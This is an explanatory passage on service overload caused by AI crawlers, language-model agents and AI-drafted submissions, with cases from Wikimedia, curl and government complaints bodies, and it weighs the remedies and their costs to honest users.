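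Bots also cost more to serve than people do, because their requests more often have to go to a main data centre. People tend to read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these on servers close to its readers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view produces about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This traffic came from ordinary crawlers copying one page after another, which doesn't require a language model.

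In a later incident, agents apparently sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's platforms. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) describes an October statement in which Wikimedia links these agents to OpenAI. Hundreds of thousands of the requests went to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers complex questions about a large public database. Wikimedia thinks they may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May.

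This is the clearest case here of agents straining a service through their own actions, and an example of the second form, exhausting a resource-intensive function. It is weaker evidence of an attack. The agents were probably gathering information, since their other reported activity was mainly test edits and failed attempts to fetch data from other sites through a public note-taking tool. Wikimedia also describes them as only one possible cause of the outage.

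### Too many good bug reports

A flood of bug reports can do harm even when the reports are useful. Worthless reports were the problem for curl, a free program for transferring data that many other programs depend on. Its small team, led by Daniel Stenberg, used to pay people who reported security flaws. The team ended these rewards because it received so many worthless reports written by language models in 2025 and early 2026.

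The worthless reports largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the average was more than one report a day. His *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026 described several days that month with about ten new reports each.

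A true report takes the curl team longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to confirm the flaw, fix it and write a public warning. A better filter would therefore not have saved the team much work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team can't ignore minor flaws either, since someone else can have them entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Many of the new reports concern combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

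Models did much of the searching and nearly all the reports involved AI in some way, but people generally directed the work. The curl project invited some of the reports by joining a programme in which Anthropic scans important free software for flaws, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of November 14, 2026. The first delivery contained 45 findings. By mid-November, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, which are still worth fixing.

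### Complaints, claims and public comments

The broadest evidence about government comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They looked for surges in 12 countries and kept only those that officials or a reputable outside source had attributed to AI, which left 84 cases out of 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of the cases, a language model made it easy to produce sophisticated legal text, and people almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Their term "agentic flooding" can mislead because they count ordinary chatbots as agents.

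Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half of the cases showed both changes. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win.

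The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. It may also have missed cases involving agents, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than an agent's short entries in a form.

British evidence also leaves AI's role in rising complaints uncertain. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. He calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal", though he would be surprised if AI had no role. He also cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That is better evidence that people use AI to write complaints, but some of them would have complained without it.

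Large totals may also exaggerate the work involved. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a Sydney go-kart track whose supporters used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record was 800. The track's operator, who had an obvious reason to give a high estimate, said staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. The submissions averaged about 94 words, and one person reading 200 words a minute would finish them in 29 hours, though staff also have to register and summarise them.

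Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) lists hiring among the activities that AI-written text has overwhelmed, but gives no figures. There is even less evidence about stock held in shopping carts. Impart Security (2026), which sells bot protection, describes a product that sells out in under a minute and is still sitting in abandoned carts two days later, but the example is illustrative rather than measured and involves ordinary bots, not language model agents.

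None of this evidence shows a deliberate denial of service attack by language model agents. The closest in purpose are a few cases collected by Schmitz and colleagues, in which organised hostile campaigns sent mass information requests or challenged voters' registrations. The study found that language models were used to generate text in these cases, but an attack by agents would also need software that operated the websites. Banks have seen agents contact their call centres, but there is no published evidence that the calls overwhelmed staff.

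### What the remedies cost honest users

A service can block an attacker without harming anyone who needs it, but overload caused by honest users is much harder to deal with, because any measure that shortens the queue by turning people away will also reject some genuine claims.

The quickest way for an overloaded service to cope is to stop accepting requests temporarily. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 except from customers with paid support contracts, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers needed the rest, and the team acknowledged that an urgent report might have to wait until August. A volunteer project can close for a month, but a benefits office can't, because the people waiting may have nothing to live on.

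Limiting the number of submissions per person does less damage. curl now allows each contributor only two proposed changes at a time, so that they finish one properly before sending more. But it doesn't shorten a 4,000-page letter, and it can hurt someone with several real problems, such as a disabled man who needs to appeal against three decisions at once. A page limit with exceptions for complicated cases would deal with long letters more directly.

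Limits also fail if people can easily return under another name. LWN, a news site on free software, reports that bans at curl worked poorly because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Identity checks would help, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend them for the most exposed services. The checks can also save honest applicants time if the office fills in the details it already holds. However, they exclude people without documents and may discourage someone from asking a public body an awkward question. They also don't reduce the load when many people each appeal once.

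Fees reduce the number of requests, but they select people by what they can afford. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims. Claims fell by roughly two thirds, and the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees apparently deterred good claims at least as much as bad ones. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests in response to AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees for welfare applications are illegal in many places.

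A refundable deposit is fairer where turning up proves that a booking was genuine. With a deposit of £10 a head, the woman who booked five tables for four would have £200 tied up, and would lose £160 if she used one table and forgot to cancel the other four. A diner who keeps her booking pays nothing extra, though the restaurant needs an exception for people who fall ill and another way to book for people without a card. Deposits work badly for benefit appeals, because if only winners get their money back, everyone who had a reasonable case and lost has in effect paid a fee.

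Automated triage, in which software sorts cases before a person sees them, raises the office's capacity instead. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge, usually for one step of the process. Triage becomes dangerous when the software can reject people. Suppose it rejects 15 of the 110 cases that arrive each day, leaving 95 for staff. The average wait falls to 0.2 days, but if one of those 15 rejections is wrong each day, about 250 people a year lose a genuine claim without anyone having read it. Software that only summarises cases and groups similar ones can provide much of the same benefit, and a person who makes each decision has a better chance of catching its mistakes.

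Services can ask people to behave better with almost no effort, but this probably achieves little. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, suggests wording that asks people to check AI-drafted requests before sending them. This may help people who didn't know that chatbots make mistakes. According to LWN, when curl required people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI, they admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it.

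Some remedies make one person's request useful to others. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) notes that each request made through its website WhatDoTheyKnow adds to a public record, so the next person may not need to ask. curl tried something similar in October by making reports of low and medium severity public, so that outsiders can help check and fix them. More than 50 such reports arrived in the first few weeks. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

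Publishing old answers won't help when 1,000 people want the same job or grant. For such cases, mySociety describes the British Academy's approach of setting a minimum score and then choosing partly at random among the applicants who reach it. Employers could do the same. Candidates who reached the minimum score would then gain nothing by polishing their applications further. However, the best candidate might lose to a merely good one, and an agent could still apply for a very large number of jobs on one person's behalf.

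*The end to governing in prose* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes removing much of the need to apply for benefits. A government that already knows enough about someone's circumstances, with her consent, could tell her what it thinks she is entitled to and ask her to correct any mistakes. This would help people who never apply as well as those who now rely on a chatbot. It works best for benefits with precise rules, such as a pension that depends on age and contributions. It is less suited to deciding whether someone is too ill to work, and Loosemore acknowledges that rules a machine can apply leave less room for judgement.

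Such a redesign can take years, while an office can often raise a fee or close an online form in weeks. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think governments may well respond to a sudden surge by making services harder to use. Making the form more complicated would be a particularly poor choice, because an agent can complete the extra pages but many of the people who most need the benefit cannot.
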